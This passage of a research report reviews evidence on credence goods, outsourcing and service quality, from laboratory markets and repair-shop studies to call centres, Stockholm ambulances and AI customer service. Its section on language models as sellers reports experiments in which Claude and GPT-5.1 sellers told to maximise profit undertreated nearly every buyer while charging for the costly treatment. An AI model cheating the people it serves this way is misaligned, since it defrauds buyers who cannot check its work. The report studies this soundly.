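Low prices may have encouraged undertreatment. With competition and no rule, sellers who found customers had posted an average price of 5.73 for the expensive treatment, which cost them 6 to provide. At that price, a seller lost money by treating a big problem correctly. In the markets without liability, sellers who posted a higher price for the expensive treatment were less likely to undertreat. However, sellers set their own prices, and honest ones may have charged more because they expected to give the expensive treatment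 more often.

Under liability, competition also lowered sellers' earnings to 1.23 points a round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by not selling. Real firms would eventually leave such a market, so its high efficiency might not last.

Reputation made buyers more trusting but did little to improve how sellers treated them. When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but not choose among them, the share who bought in the market with no rule rose from 45 to 63 per cent, yet sellers undertreated about as often as before. Buyers knew only how a seller had treated them, not how it had treated others.

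Competition had a much better effect in a similar experiment on experience goods. Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran reported in 2007 that it raised efficiency more than reputation alone did. Every buyer in their market needed high quality, so buyers always discovered when a seller had cheated. In the 2011 market, a seller who gave everyone the cheap treatment disappointed only the half of buyers who had big problems. The other buyers had no complaint, although the seller would have cheated them too if their problems had been big.

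### Competing on price or on quality

In the 2011 comparison, buyers gained the freedom to avoid a seller, which should encourage honesty, but prices also fell, which may discourage it. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) examined the effect of price more directly by comparing laboratory markets in which sellers competed on price with markets in which prices were fixed, while letting sellers build a reputation. Fraud was significantly higher with price competition. The researchers attribute this to the fall in prices, which kept sellers from competing on quality.

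This is the clearest laboratory evidence that price pressure can lower hidden quality. It also fits Klein and Leffler's argument that reputation keeps a seller honest only if the seller has profits to lose. If prices are fixed above cost, each returning customer is profitable, and sellers can attract more customers only through a good record. Once sellers can cut prices, they can also attract customers that way, but they earn less from each one.

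### Garages, dentists and repair shops

By contrast, Rasch and Waibel (2018) found that more intense competition lowered German garages' incentive to defraud customers. Their paper, *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market*, used data from Germany's main motoring club, which regularly checks the reliability of garages nationwide. In the 2015 version of the study, they also found that competent garages had less incentive to overcharge, while garages in a critical financial situation or with little concern for their reputation had more.

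The financial result complicates the one about competition, because rivals could cut a garage's profits until it is in trouble and starts to overcharge. Rasch and Waibel control for each garage's finances, so their estimate of competition's effect compares garages in similar financial health and leaves out any fraud that competition causes in this way. Garages with many rivals may also differ from isolated ones in ways the data do not capture.

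Dentists show a similar pattern. In *Health services as credence goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than a quarter recommended treatment anyway. The number of dentists in the area made no significant difference, but dentists with little work at the time were more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment. Both studies suggest that a shortage of money or customers matters more than the number of rivals, although rivals can cause the shortage.

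In a third field study, sellers treated buyers worse when the buyers cared less about price. Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter (2016) had customers take computers with a known fault to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70, but it was more than 80 per cent higher when the customer mentioned that insurance would pay, mainly because shops replaced parts unnecessarily and charged for more hours than they had worked.

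The three field studies mostly concern overtreatment and overcharging, which both raise the buyer's bill. Buyers who compare prices have some protection against both, even if they don't understand the repair. Undertreatment, by contrast, lets the seller offer a lower price. The field studies are therefore good evidence that competition can restrain inflated bills, but weaker evidence about an AI vendor that saves money on testing. Mimra and colleagues studied a market in which sellers could undertreat as well as overcharge, so their result is more relevant to AI, although it comes from a game rather than a real market.

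### Second opinions and ratings

A buyer who cannot judge a seller's advice could ask another seller. In *On the value of second opinions* (2021), Parampreet Bindra and colleagues tested this with computer repairs. Some customers told the repair shop another expert's diagnosis. This did not raise the share of successful repairs or lower the average price.

A buyer may benefit from keeping a second opinion private and using it to choose between sellers. This is easy with AI, because a company can send the same question to two vendors' models without telling either vendor. If the answers disagree, at least one needs checking, although both models can also make the same mistake.

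In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) studied whether online information helps customers buying computer repairs. Some customers looked up the fault online and told the shop what they thought it was. They paid more on average than customers who said nothing. But online ratings helped customers find shops that did appropriate work at reasonable prices, especially on sites that filtered out untrustworthy reviews.

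Ratings of computer repairs are useful partly because customers can tell whether the computer works again. But if a retailer's AI agent wrongly says that sale items cannot be returned, a shopper who believes it has no reason to leave a bad review. Ratings of AI agents are therefore likely to reflect speed and tone more than accuracy, unless the reviewers have tested the answers.

### Language models as sellers

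Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, as the seller. The treatments and values were the same as in the 2011 experiment, except that a seller without customers earned nothing. Each market lasted one round, so nobody could build a reputation.

Erlei first ran markets with human buyers and human sellers. With no rule, 66 per cent of buyers bought, and income reached 61 per cent of the maximum. He then replaced the sellers with the AI, told it to maximise the seller's profit, and told buyers that the sellers were AI. The AI gave every buyer the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Only 44 to 50 per cent of buyers bought, depending on the data the AI was given about earlier markets, and income fell to about 38 per cent of the maximum.

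Four AI sellers still earned between 5.2 and 10 points in total, compared with 3.2 for four human sellers. The combined earnings of four buyers fell from 7.4 points to at most 3.6, and in two of the three versions they lost money. A seller would therefore gain by having the AI act for them, even though it reduced the total earnings of buyers and sellers.

Liability removed most of the difference in efficiency between markets with AI sellers and those with human sellers. Buyers were equally willing to buy from either, and the market achieved about 84 per cent of its maximum income in both cases. But the AI sellers usually charged more, so buyers still earned less with them in two of the three versions.

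A seller that earns the same profit from either treatment has no financial reason to cheat, but buyers can still be wrong to trust it. In one version under verifiability, Erlei showed the AI seller 300 examples of how human buyers had chosen between sellers. The AI then set prices of 4 and 8, which earned it the same profit from either treatment. Buyers trusted it as much as they trusted human sellers, but it gave all of them the cheap treatment.

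### When human and AI sellers compete

In his last experiment, Erlei let human sellers choose whether to hand their decisions to the AI, and a large majority did. Buyers could see which sellers had used it and could choose one who hadn't, if their group included one.

When the AI's only goal was the seller's profit, and buyers did not know this, it attracted them with low prices. With no rule in place, it posted prices of 3 and 5, lower than those of most human sellers. It always gave the cheap treatment and charged 5, so the average buyer could expect to gain nothing, compared with 1.6 for staying out of the market. Even so, only 20 per cent of buyers chose a human seller. When Erlei told buyers the AI's goal, that share rose to 53 per cent.

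This experiment is close to the situation in which price pressure would favour inadequately checked AI. A cheaper AI service drew buyers away from people who charged more, even though it was a bad deal, but it lost much of its advantage when buyers learned what it was designed to do. Erlei set the AI's goal in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that competition made the AI dishonest.

Disclosure had a larger effect when sellers could choose the AI's goal. They could tell it to maximise their own profit, maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller, or aim only for fairness. They could also give it no goal. A small majority of sellers who used the AI chose a goal that took the buyer's earnings into account. When there was no rule and the goals were hidden, 66 per cent of buyers bought, and the market achieved 52 per cent of its maximum income. When buyers could see the goals, 80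 per cent bought, and income rose to 74 per cent of the maximum. The share of buyers choosing a profit-maximising AI fell from 53 to 11 per cent, while the share choosing one that maximised combined earnings rose from 20 to 58 per cent.

Competition rewarded honesty here because buyers could see something that predicted it. But with no rule, sellers earned the most when the AI maximised profit and buyers did not know this, so sellers would have little reason to disclose the AI's goal voluntarily. Erlei also ensured that every disclosure was true, but he expects that without regulation, buyers would mostly dismiss such statements as cheap talk.

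Knowing an AI's goal would help less if its mistakes were accidental. The sellers in this experiment always knew which treatment the buyer needed, so an AI whose goal was to help could always do so. But a support agent whose goal is to give the right refund policy may still get it wrong, and buyers can't infer its error rate from that goal.

### When AI buys as well as sells

Companies may also use AI to choose suppliers. When Erlei used Claude for both buyers and sellers, no buyer bought unless sellers were liable. The buyers expected the sellers to cheat. They were right about sellers that had no stated goal or were told to maximise profit, but they also avoided sellers that would have been honest.

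Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated this with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, and added markets that lasted 16 rounds. Prices were high at first, and few buyers bought from profit-maximising sellers. The sellers then cut their prices, and from the fourth round almost every buyer bought, even though the sellers continued to undertreat nearly everyone.

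The AI buyers considered price levels but not the incentives those prices gave the seller. Even when they could recognise profit-maximising sellers from earlier rounds, they went back to low-priced ones that had cheated them. Over the 16 rounds, the four buyers in these markets earned $55 in total, but could have earned $102 by never buying anything.

The table compares these markets with the human market from 2011, with competition, no rule and no way to recognise sellers.

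| Sellers | Average price paid | Big problems undertreated |
|---|---|---|
| Human students | 5.35 | 73% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 4.66 | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.1, own profit | 3.95 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 4.37 | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, combined earnings | 3.43 | 6% |

Lower prices did not cause the undertreatment. Sellers that were not instructed to consider the buyer intended to cheat from the first round, when prices were still high. The sellers with the lowest prices were among the most honest. These sellers lost money on average, so a real firm could not copy them for long. Competition reduced the money buyers lost to cheating but did not eliminate cheating, as in the duopoly model of Zhang and colleagues.

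Trade was also more concentrated among AI agents than among people. When no goal was stated, an AI seller that had any customers served about three of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 in the human market. If many companies let similar AI agents choose their suppliers, one cheap vendor could win most of the business before anyone noticed its errors.

### Labels for good and bad AI

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei and colleagues studied whether disclosure helps people choose between AI systems. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time, and lemons (bad systems) were right 15 per cent of the time.

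The experiment had a 3×2 design. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants saw either no information about the systems or a label giving each one's test accuracy. The label was only partly informative, because a third of the lemons also had high test scores. Another 30 people chose from nine lemons and one good system, with enough information to identify the good one.

People in earlier studies were right about 50 to 60 per cent of the time on such tasks. With six lemons, they would therefore do better answering on their own than choosing a system at random, but better still choosing one with a high score. The table shows how often the AI would be right under each strategy, and how many more correct answers participants gave with labels than without.

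| Lemons among ten systems | AI right if chosen at random | AI right if chosen from high scorers | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Labels helped because people who delegated chose better systems. They did not change how often people delegated. With nine lemons, even a high-scoring system was usually bad, and the best strategy was to answer without AI, but many participants still delegated.

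Full information helped much more, adding about three correct answers in ten compared with no information. Participants still delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions, though they could always pick a system that was right 90 per cent of the time. They earned nearly a fifth less than they would have by always delegating. The researchers suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI. Information about quality therefore does not guarantee that buyers will reward it.

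The AI in this experiment was an experience good, because participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right. They got ten new systems each time, so they could not return to one that had worked, but they could learn how common lemons were. They learned little, even with 30 rounds of feedback. A buyer who never sees the right answer would have even less to learn from. The experiment tested how buyers respond to labels. It could not test how vendors would respond to those buyers, because it fixed the price and had no real sellers.

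### From students to companies

Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online, who played for small sums. A bank buying an AI customer-service agent has engineers who can test it on old customer questions before the bank signs, and lawyers who can write a contract that covers errors. Participants could do neither, so the experiments probably exaggerate how helpless a large corporate buyer is. They may be a better guide to a small shop that signs up on a website.

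Companies may also be less honest than students. More than a quarter of the sellers in the 2011 market with no rule always gave the right treatment, even though nobody would have punished them for undertreating. A manager with a sales target may be less free to give up profit out of decency, although a company can also hire honest managers or care about its reputation over a longer period than the experiment's 16 rounds.

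Sellers in the laboratory make a new choice for every buyer and know exactly what that buyer needs. AI vendors usually do neither, so the experiments could not show a demanding client improving the product for everyone, or a vendor unknowingly providing less than customers need.

Unlike many buyers of AI, buyers in the standard market also know when a treatment has failed, because they see their earnings after each round. Competition did little to stop undertreatment even though buyers could see many of the failures, and it would probably do less if they could see fewer.

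The largest difference is who bears the loss from bad quality. In all the laboratory markets, the buyer who chose the seller also bore the loss. None included a third person, like the retailer's shoppers, who could be harmed by the buyer's choice.

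## What outsourcing and offshoring did to service quality

A bank's customers, unlike the buyers in the laboratory, did not choose the call centre that answered them. Researchers have estimated how much quality fell when companies outsourced call-centre work, and who could detect the decline.

### Why companies moved their calls

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American companies moved customer service to countries such as India and the Philippines to cut costs, according to destinationCRM's *Re-shoring Contact Centers*. *How Does Customer Service Offshoring Impact Customer Satisfaction?* (Whitaker, Krishnan and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that staff account for 65 per cent of a service centre's operating expenses, and that outsourcing and offshoring can reduce total costs by 25 to 30 per cent.

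Lower wages did not always make results cheaper. In one British comparison that Whitaker and colleagues cite, UK agents closed ten sales a day and offshore agents closed four. At those rates, an offshore sale costs less only if the offshore agent costs less than 40 per cent as much as a UK agent.

A company could also outsource calls to a supplier in its own country, or open an offshore centre that it owned and staffed itself, known as a captive centre. Comparing these arrangements helps separate the effect of distance from the effect of handing the work to another firm.

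### Paying by the hour, the minute or the call

Karen Colvin's guide for the consultancy COPC, *What are the best contractual terms for a BPO payment model?*, describes the usual ways of paying a supplier. The table draws on the guide and adds what each method implies for a supplier that hurries its calls.

| The client pays for | Who bears the cost of idle agents | What the supplier gains by hurrying |
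|---|---|---|
| Each hour an agent is logged in (the most common) | Client | Nothing |
| Each minute an agent spends on customers | Supplier | Nothing, since longer calls bring in more |
| Each completed call or message | Supplier | More paid calls per hour |
| Each agent | Client | Nothing |

A client that pays by the hour or minute wants short calls, so it may set a target for average handling time. This is the average time an agent spends on each call, including any notes afterwards. The target creates the same pressure to hurry as payment by the call.

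Suppose an agent costs the supplier $12 an hour and the client pays $2 a call. If the agent spends six minutes on each call and solves 85 per cent of problems, the agent takes ten calls an hour and the supplier keeps $8 an hour. If the agent cuts calls to four minutes and solves only half the problems, the agent takes 15 calls an hour and the supplier keeps $18.

Average handling time has fallen by a third. But if customers keep calling until someone solves their problem, each problem now takes an average of two calls instead of 1.2, and eight minutes of an agent's time instead of seven. The client pays $4 for each solved problem instead of $2.35, and will not notice the increase unless it links repeat calls to the first one.

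Paying only for solved problems, as Intercom's customers do in principle, is a partial remedy. *Call Center Outsourcing* (2008) analyses this kind of contract mathematically and finds that it can lead a supplier to hire the right number of agents, but that service quality still falls short of what would be best for client and supplier together. This is probably because the supplier bears the whole cost of extra effort but receives only part of what a solved problem is worth to the client.

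Real contracts often combine several terms. *Call Center Outsourcing Contracts Under Information Asymmetry* examines contracts modelled on those of one large supplier. They include payment by time or by call, service-level agreements (measured targets, often with penalties or bonuses), and limits on how fast agents work and how many callers give up waiting. These terms mostly govern staffing and speed. Colvin recommends also tying part of the payment to customer satisfaction, resolution rates and service quality.

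### Customer satisfaction at 150 companies

Whitaker and colleagues tested how customers' opinions changed when companies outsourced or offshored their service. They studied 150 North American firms and business units from 1998 to 2006; 103 sold services and 47 made goods. They measured opinions with the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which scores each company from 0 to 100 based on yearly interviews with about 250 of its customers.

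Companies did not have to report offshoring, so one researcher searched news coverage of every firm, looking through at least 60,000 articles and closely reading at least 1,500. The researcher recorded whether each firm used each arrangement in each year. The team estimated how satisfaction varied with these arrangements, controlling for the firm's size, its industry's concentration, the general rise in scores over time, and whether it made goods or sold services. The table shows the estimated difference in satisfaction, in points, for "front office" work, meaning calls and emails with customers.

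| Arrangement | Firms using it | Satisfaction | Perceived quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced abroad | 32 | −1.25 | −0.85 |
| Outsourced at home | 51 | −0.62 (weakly significant) | −0.66 |
| Captive centre abroad | 4 | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.59 (not significant) |

Even the largest of these effects is small. The average satisfaction score was 75.4, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so outsourcing calls abroad was associated with a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

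However, the index covers all of a company's customers, including many who never call. If one customer in five had called and the others were unaffected, an average fall of 1.25 points would mean a fall of about six points among the callers. The coding also treats a firm that sent a few calls abroad the same as one that sent them all.

Coding errors probably hide some of the effect too, because random errors usually pull an estimate towards zero. When India's software trade association checked which firms were offshoring to India in the summer of 2005, its records matched the news reports for 80 per cent of them.

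Other errors could exaggerate the effect. A company that moves its calls abroad may also be cutting other costs, such as repairs, and customers may be reacting to that. The study's statistical checks supported its method, but an observational study cannot rule out this explanation.

### Another firm or another country

Whitaker and colleagues suggest that customers' dissatisfaction may come from outsourcing rather than distance. Satisfaction was also lower at firms that outsourced calls within North America, but no lower at firms that ran their own call centres abroad. In an earlier study they cite, customers rated problem-solving higher at an offshore centre run by the company itself than at an offshore outsourced one. An outside agent may know less about the client's products. Training can also deteriorate when the client trains a few of the supplier's best people, who train colleagues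 abroad, who then train others.

The evidence on captive centres is inconclusive because it covers only four such firms. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of 1.9, so it includes an effect as bad as that of outsourcing abroad. Among manufacturers, captive centres were associated with perceived quality 1.5 points lower, a statistically significant difference.

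Domestic outsourcing is a better guide than outsourcing abroad. It was associated with lower satisfaction in both halves of the study period, by 2.4 points up to 2002 and 1.3 points afterwards, while outsourcing abroad had no significant effect in either half. Distance therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it may make the problem worse.

The researchers also found that outsourcing abroad lowered satisfaction by 1.66 points at manufacturers but had no significant effect at service firms. They suggest that a bank's customers accept a foreign agent because the call is how they get the service, while someone with a broken television is already annoyed and wants it fixed. But the estimate for service firms was also negative, at −0.60, and the gap between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance, so the study does not show that service firms could offshore without harming satisfaction.

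### Calls that did not solve the problem

Surveys of callers found a much larger gap. In 2007, the research firm CFI Group surveyed call-centre customers in six American industries. Those who thought the centre was outside the United States rated the call 26 points lower on a 100-point scale than those who thought it was inside, and were almost twice as likely to say they would leave the company (Retail IT Insights, *Issue Resolution And Offshoring Have Major Impact On Customer Satisfaction*, 2007).

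Unsolved problems seem to explain much of this. Almost a fifth of callers hung up without a solution, and 43 per cent of those said they would definitely take their business elsewhere. Agents who spoke clearly solved the problem 88 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for those who communicated poorly. Sheri Teodoru, who wrote the study, told destinationCRM that failure to solve the problem in one call was the biggest source of dissatisfaction.

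The 26-point gap depends on where callers thought the agent was. A caller who had a bad experience may be quicker to assume that the centre was abroad, and one who resents offshoring may give a good call a low score. CFI also sells advice on customer satisfaction. Its surveys and the study by Whitaker and colleagues are not fully independent of each other, because Claes Fornell, one of the study's researchers, founded CFI, and both use the same index's methods.

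Clients bore some of the consequences of unsolved calls through their own staff. *The high costs of outsourcing* (O'Brady, Doellgast and Blatter, 2024) combined interviews with a survey of 1,894 in-house call-centre workers at six American telecommunications employers. Customers often reached these workers after a supplier's agent had made a mistake or failed to help. Workers who spent more time correcting suppliers' errors reported more abuse from customers, and this abuse was associated with exhaustion, lower job satisfaction and absence.

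In an earlier survey of unionised workers, *Making Call Center Jobs Better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) found that 81 per cent dealt with suppliers' errors or misconduct at least several times a week. Only about 5 per cent of the workforce responded, the report was for their union, and most respondents feared losing their jobs to outsourcing. The figure is therefore probably too high for the whole workforce, but it shows that such errors were a familiar part of the job.

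Repairs of this kind can use up much of the saving. Suppose 100 calls cost $280 in-house and $200 at a supplier, a saving of 29 per cent. If ten of those calls come back to the company's own agents and each takes $5 of their time, the saving falls to $30, or 11 per cent, though a manager who compares only the price per call will still calculate 29 per cent.

### Why offshoring grew anyway

Whitaker and colleagues tried to explain why companies sent more calls abroad even though customers said they disliked it. In one survey they cite, 81 per cent of customers disapproved of the practice, but only 16 per cent were boycotting a company because of it. Customers who threaten to leave after a bad call also often stay.

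Customers who change bank or airline may lose card rewards or frequent-flyer miles, and those who refuse to buy from any company that offshores may have to pay more. The most negative customers also tended to be older, with less education and lower incomes, and companies may have cared less about keeping them.

For many companies, the savings were probably worth the loss of goodwill. The University of Michigan's *Offshoring*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, says that the average decline in satisfaction is associated with a fall of 1 to 5 per cent in a company's market value. A company that earns a profit of 10 per cent of revenue and spends 2 per cent of revenue on customer service would raise its profit by 5 per cent if it cut that spending by a quarter, about the same percentage as the largest of those falls in market value.

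The timing also favoured offshoring. Teodoru warned that the savings come at once, while customers leave gradually. A manager with an annual budget could therefore benefit from offshoring even if it eventually hurt the company.

Companies may have expected quality to improve as well. Outsourcing "back office" work abroad, such as accounting and computer support, was associated with lower satisfaction up to 2002, but not significantly after that. Whitaker and colleagues think this change could have encouraged firms to persist with call centres.

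There is no sign that lower prices made up for worse service. Customers' satisfaction depends partly on value for money, so if companies had passed on their savings, satisfaction should have fallen less than perceived quality did. At firms that outsourced calls abroad, the estimated fall in satisfaction was larger than the fall in perceived quality, although the difference may be due to chance.

### Bringing calls home

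Some companies did reverse course on offshoring. According to Quality Digest's *Outsourcing Call Centers Is Bad for the Bottom Line* (2010), the share of consumers whose latest call went to an offshore agent fell from 15 per cent in 2008 to 9 per cent in 2010. CFI's 2010 survey found that satisfaction with offshore centres was 27 per cent lower than with American ones, and that offshore centres did worse in every category.

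Companies may also have brought calls back for reasons other than complaints. American unemployment was high in 2010, which made offshoring politically awkward, and destinationCRM also mentions cheaper telecommunications at home and a shift to service over the web. Neither account compares a company's resolution rate before and after it brought its calls back, which would be the best test of whether quality improved.

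The same difficulty applies to recent decisions. AT&T plans to bring customer service jobs back to the United States by 2027 (Keith, 2026, *AT&T to Bring Back Customer Service Jobs to U.S. by 2027*). Four months before that report, *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (The Star, 2026) described outsourcing firms in the Philippines and India preparing to resist American restrictions. AT&T may therefore be responding to politics as much as to its customers.

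### Who paid when software projects ran over

Clients could rely on a supplier's reputation when a contract could not protect them. *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2000) studied 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote customised software. Neither side knows how difficult such a project is until work begins. When it takes longer than planned, the client can blame the programmers, who can blame the client for changing its mind, and a court would struggle to decide who is right.

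The contract determines who initially bears the risk of overruns. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier pays for any overrun, which protects the client from a careless supplier but lets the client keep asking for more work. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the hours worked, so a supplier could waste time at the client's expense. Olken (2008) explains in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* that suppliers therefore prefer time and materials, but clients should agree to it only with a supplier they trust.

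The theory predicts more time-and-materials contracts for older firms, which have survived by keeping some of their clients, and for firms working again with the same client or for a parent company. Banerjee and Duflo found that both the type of contract and the final division of costs after renegotiation varied with characteristics linked to reputation, even after they allowed for differences between projects and clients. Young firms were more likely to work at a fixed price and paid a larger share of overruns.

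A good reputation was therefore worth money. *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, which analyses 93 projects by a leading Indian supplier, cites earlier findings that suppliers earn more on average from time-and-materials contracts. In Klein and Leffler's account, future profit of this kind keeps a seller honest.

But a client can easily see an overrun, such as software arriving three months late, even if it cannot prove who is to blame. A hidden fault may not appear for years, and a fixed price can discourage the supplier from looking for it, because the supplier isn't paid for the extra hours. The study shows that reputation helps when clients notice poor work but cannot prove it, though it provides much less evidence about poor work they never notice. Some clients also relied on certificates of a supplier's working methods, which have their own problems.

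A whole group can also share a reputation. Olken presents a model by the economist Jean Tirole in which buyers only sometimes learn that a seller has cheated. Once most sellers have a bad record, buyers distrust newcomers too, and a newcomer gains nothing by being honest. Callers who judge an agent by accent may create a similar problem for an offshore centre that provides good service.

### Faster ambulances and more deaths

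All the studies so far compare companies or callers that may have differed in other ways. In *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022) studied a setting in which chance largely determined which provider served each patient. Private firms and a public provider both run ambulances in Stockholm County. Dispatchers generally send the nearest available ambulance, regardless of who owns it, and patients cannot choose.

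Private ambulances are more common in some districts than in others, so the researchers compared only patients who called from the same small area, about 190 by 130 metres, and adjusted for the call's urgency and date. Within an area that small, which ambulance comes depends on which vehicles happen to be free or nearby. The two groups of patients were nearly identical in age, sex and medical history. Of 36 characteristics, two differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

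Private firms won five-year contracts by auction. The lowest bid won until 2011, and after that quality counted for 25 per cent. The firms received a fixed annual payment, so they earned little or nothing extra by taking more patients. The county could fine them for slow departures or for ambulances without the required staff, but not for patient deaths. The table shows how patients fared with a private ambulance compared with a public one, using more than a million call-outs from 2009 to 2016.

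| Outcome | Private compared with public | Treatment in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to the call | 8 seconds faster | Fines for delay |
| Time to reach the patient | 61 seconds faster | Monitored, no fine |
| Patients left at home | 3.2 percentage points more | None |
| Deaths within one day | 0.1 percentage points more | None |
| Deaths within three years | 0.42 percentage points more | None |

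Many of the patients were old and ill, and about 31 per cent died within three years, so the difference in three-year mortality is a relative increase of 1.4 per cent. Private firms served about 100,000 patients a year, which implies about 420 additional deaths for each year of service.

The most likely cause is the crews' judgement. Private crews diagnosed fewer heart and circulatory conditions, rated patients as less ill and more often chose a vague category such as "general other". Diagnoses of cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss, did not differ. Patients sent a private ambulance were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be admitted to hospital within a day. This suggests about a third of the extra patients left at home were ill enough that a hospital would have admitted them.

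Knutsson and Tyrefors argue that private firms saved money on staff. They found signs of longer hours, more overtime and temporary work, and less training. This part of the evidence is weaker because it relies partly on newspapers and trade unions, and some of the differences in employment records could be due to chance.

The private firms charged €93.90 an hour and the public provider €116.70, so outsourcing saved the county about €6.2 million a year. Even on the researchers' most conservative assumptions, the lost years of healthy life were worth €10 million a year.

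These results fit a 1997 theory by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. In their theory, a private contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it has a stronger incentive than a public manager to cut costs, including by lowering aspects of quality that the contract doesn't specify. But only a few private firms ran ambulances in Stockholm, and the study compares public and private ownership, not levels of competition. It cannot show how much of the harm came from the auctions' emphasis on price.

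Outsourcing does not always harm patients. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite a study in which private nursing homes in Sweden had lower mortality than public ones, and suggest that this may be because people can choose their nursing home. In *Outsourcing Public Services*, Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson (2019) find the wider evidence rather favourable overall. They organise it by how well a contract can specify quality, which is especially hard to do when quality depends on an ambulance crew's judgement. IFN's follow-up project, *Procure Better*, is examining whether stricter contracts in Stockholm can solve the problem.

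### Whether anyone could see the loss

Companies mostly tolerated the decline in call-centre service, even though callers knew when their problem hadn't been solved and companies could ask them. The decline was small on average, and it mainly affected people who needed help and the in-house agents who dealt with them afterwards. Companies that kept most of their customers had little reason to pay for better service.

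Satisfaction surveys, however, miss errors that customers do not notice. A caller who was politely given a wrong answer and believed it would have told CFI that the problem was solved. The 1.25-point fall therefore reflects only what customers noticed, and none of the call-centre studies described here measures the rest.

In Stockholm, the loss in quality was hidden because a family could not know whether another crew would have taken their relative to hospital, and the county's reports showed private ambulances arriving sooner. Even if patients had been assigned to ambulances at random, detecting a difference of 0.42 percentage points with 80 per cent probability would take about 190,000 patients in each group, while all the county's ambulances together answered 220,000 calls in 2016.

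Researchers found the deaths because Sweden records when every patient dies and because dispatchers sent ambulances without regard to who owned them. A retailer that uses a supplier to answer customers' questions about refunds can seldom make a comparison like that.

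## AI in call centres and outsourced customer service

### How many agents AI has replaced

Call centres now give AI some of the work that companies once sent abroad, but most have not cut jobs because of it. In July and August 2026, the research firm Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21 per cent of these leaders had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 per cent over 18 months. If all the organisations were the same size, AI would have removed about 3.5 per cent of agents' jobs across the group.

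Gartner (2025) found in October 2025 that 20 per cent of customer service leaders had cut agents because of AI, a share that had hardly changed in a year. Fifty-five per cent had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. According to Outsource Accelerator's *AI not replacing customer service jobs*, 74 per cent of companies used AI in customer service in at least one way.

These figures may understate the effect on jobs, because companies can shrink a department without dismissing anyone. In the 2026 survey, 45 per cent of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39 per cent were moving agents to other parts of the business, while only 20 per cent made forced cuts. A few companies have cut far more than the average. Salesforce reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to CX Dive, and its chief executive credited AI agents.

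Seven per cent of the leaders surveyed in 2026 had rehired people after earlier cuts, and another 11 per cent planned to. Gartner's analysts say companies get into this position by cutting staff based on what they expect AI to do, before it has done it. Rehiring suggests that a company noticed a problem, but the problem could as easily have been long queues as bad answers.

### Outsourcing countries

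The Philippines, the largest centre for outsourced calls, is still adding jobs. According to HRD's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026), the country's outsourcing industry ended 2025 with about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in export revenue. The industry's trade association forecasts 1.96 million workers and $42.3 billion by the end of 2026.

The association is less confident about later years. In 2022, it aimed for 2.5 million jobs and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. It now expects 1.85 to 2.14 million jobs and $43.3 to $50.5 billion in revenue, so it allows for a small fall in employment. Its president blamed AI, changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries, but did not say how much each contributed.

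Figures from other countries are less specific to call centres. India's trade association, Nasscom, estimated in early 2025 that its industry employed 5.8 million people, including software engineers, and earned about $283 billion a year. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in South Africa, where outsourcing is growing fast, AI is taking the routine calls and leaving agents with harder problems that take longer. If that is typical, a rise in average call length may mean only that AI is handling the short calls.

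### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claims for AI in customer service. In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 per cent, and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

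These comparisons probably made the AI look better than it was. If the assistant answered the simple questions and passed the difficult ones to human agents, as most such systems do, the agents would have taken longer and had less satisfied customers even if they were better at the job. The software engineer and writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it accurately recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him to a person.

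In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. It had hired two freelance agents by then, and a spokesperson said it was "still AI-first".

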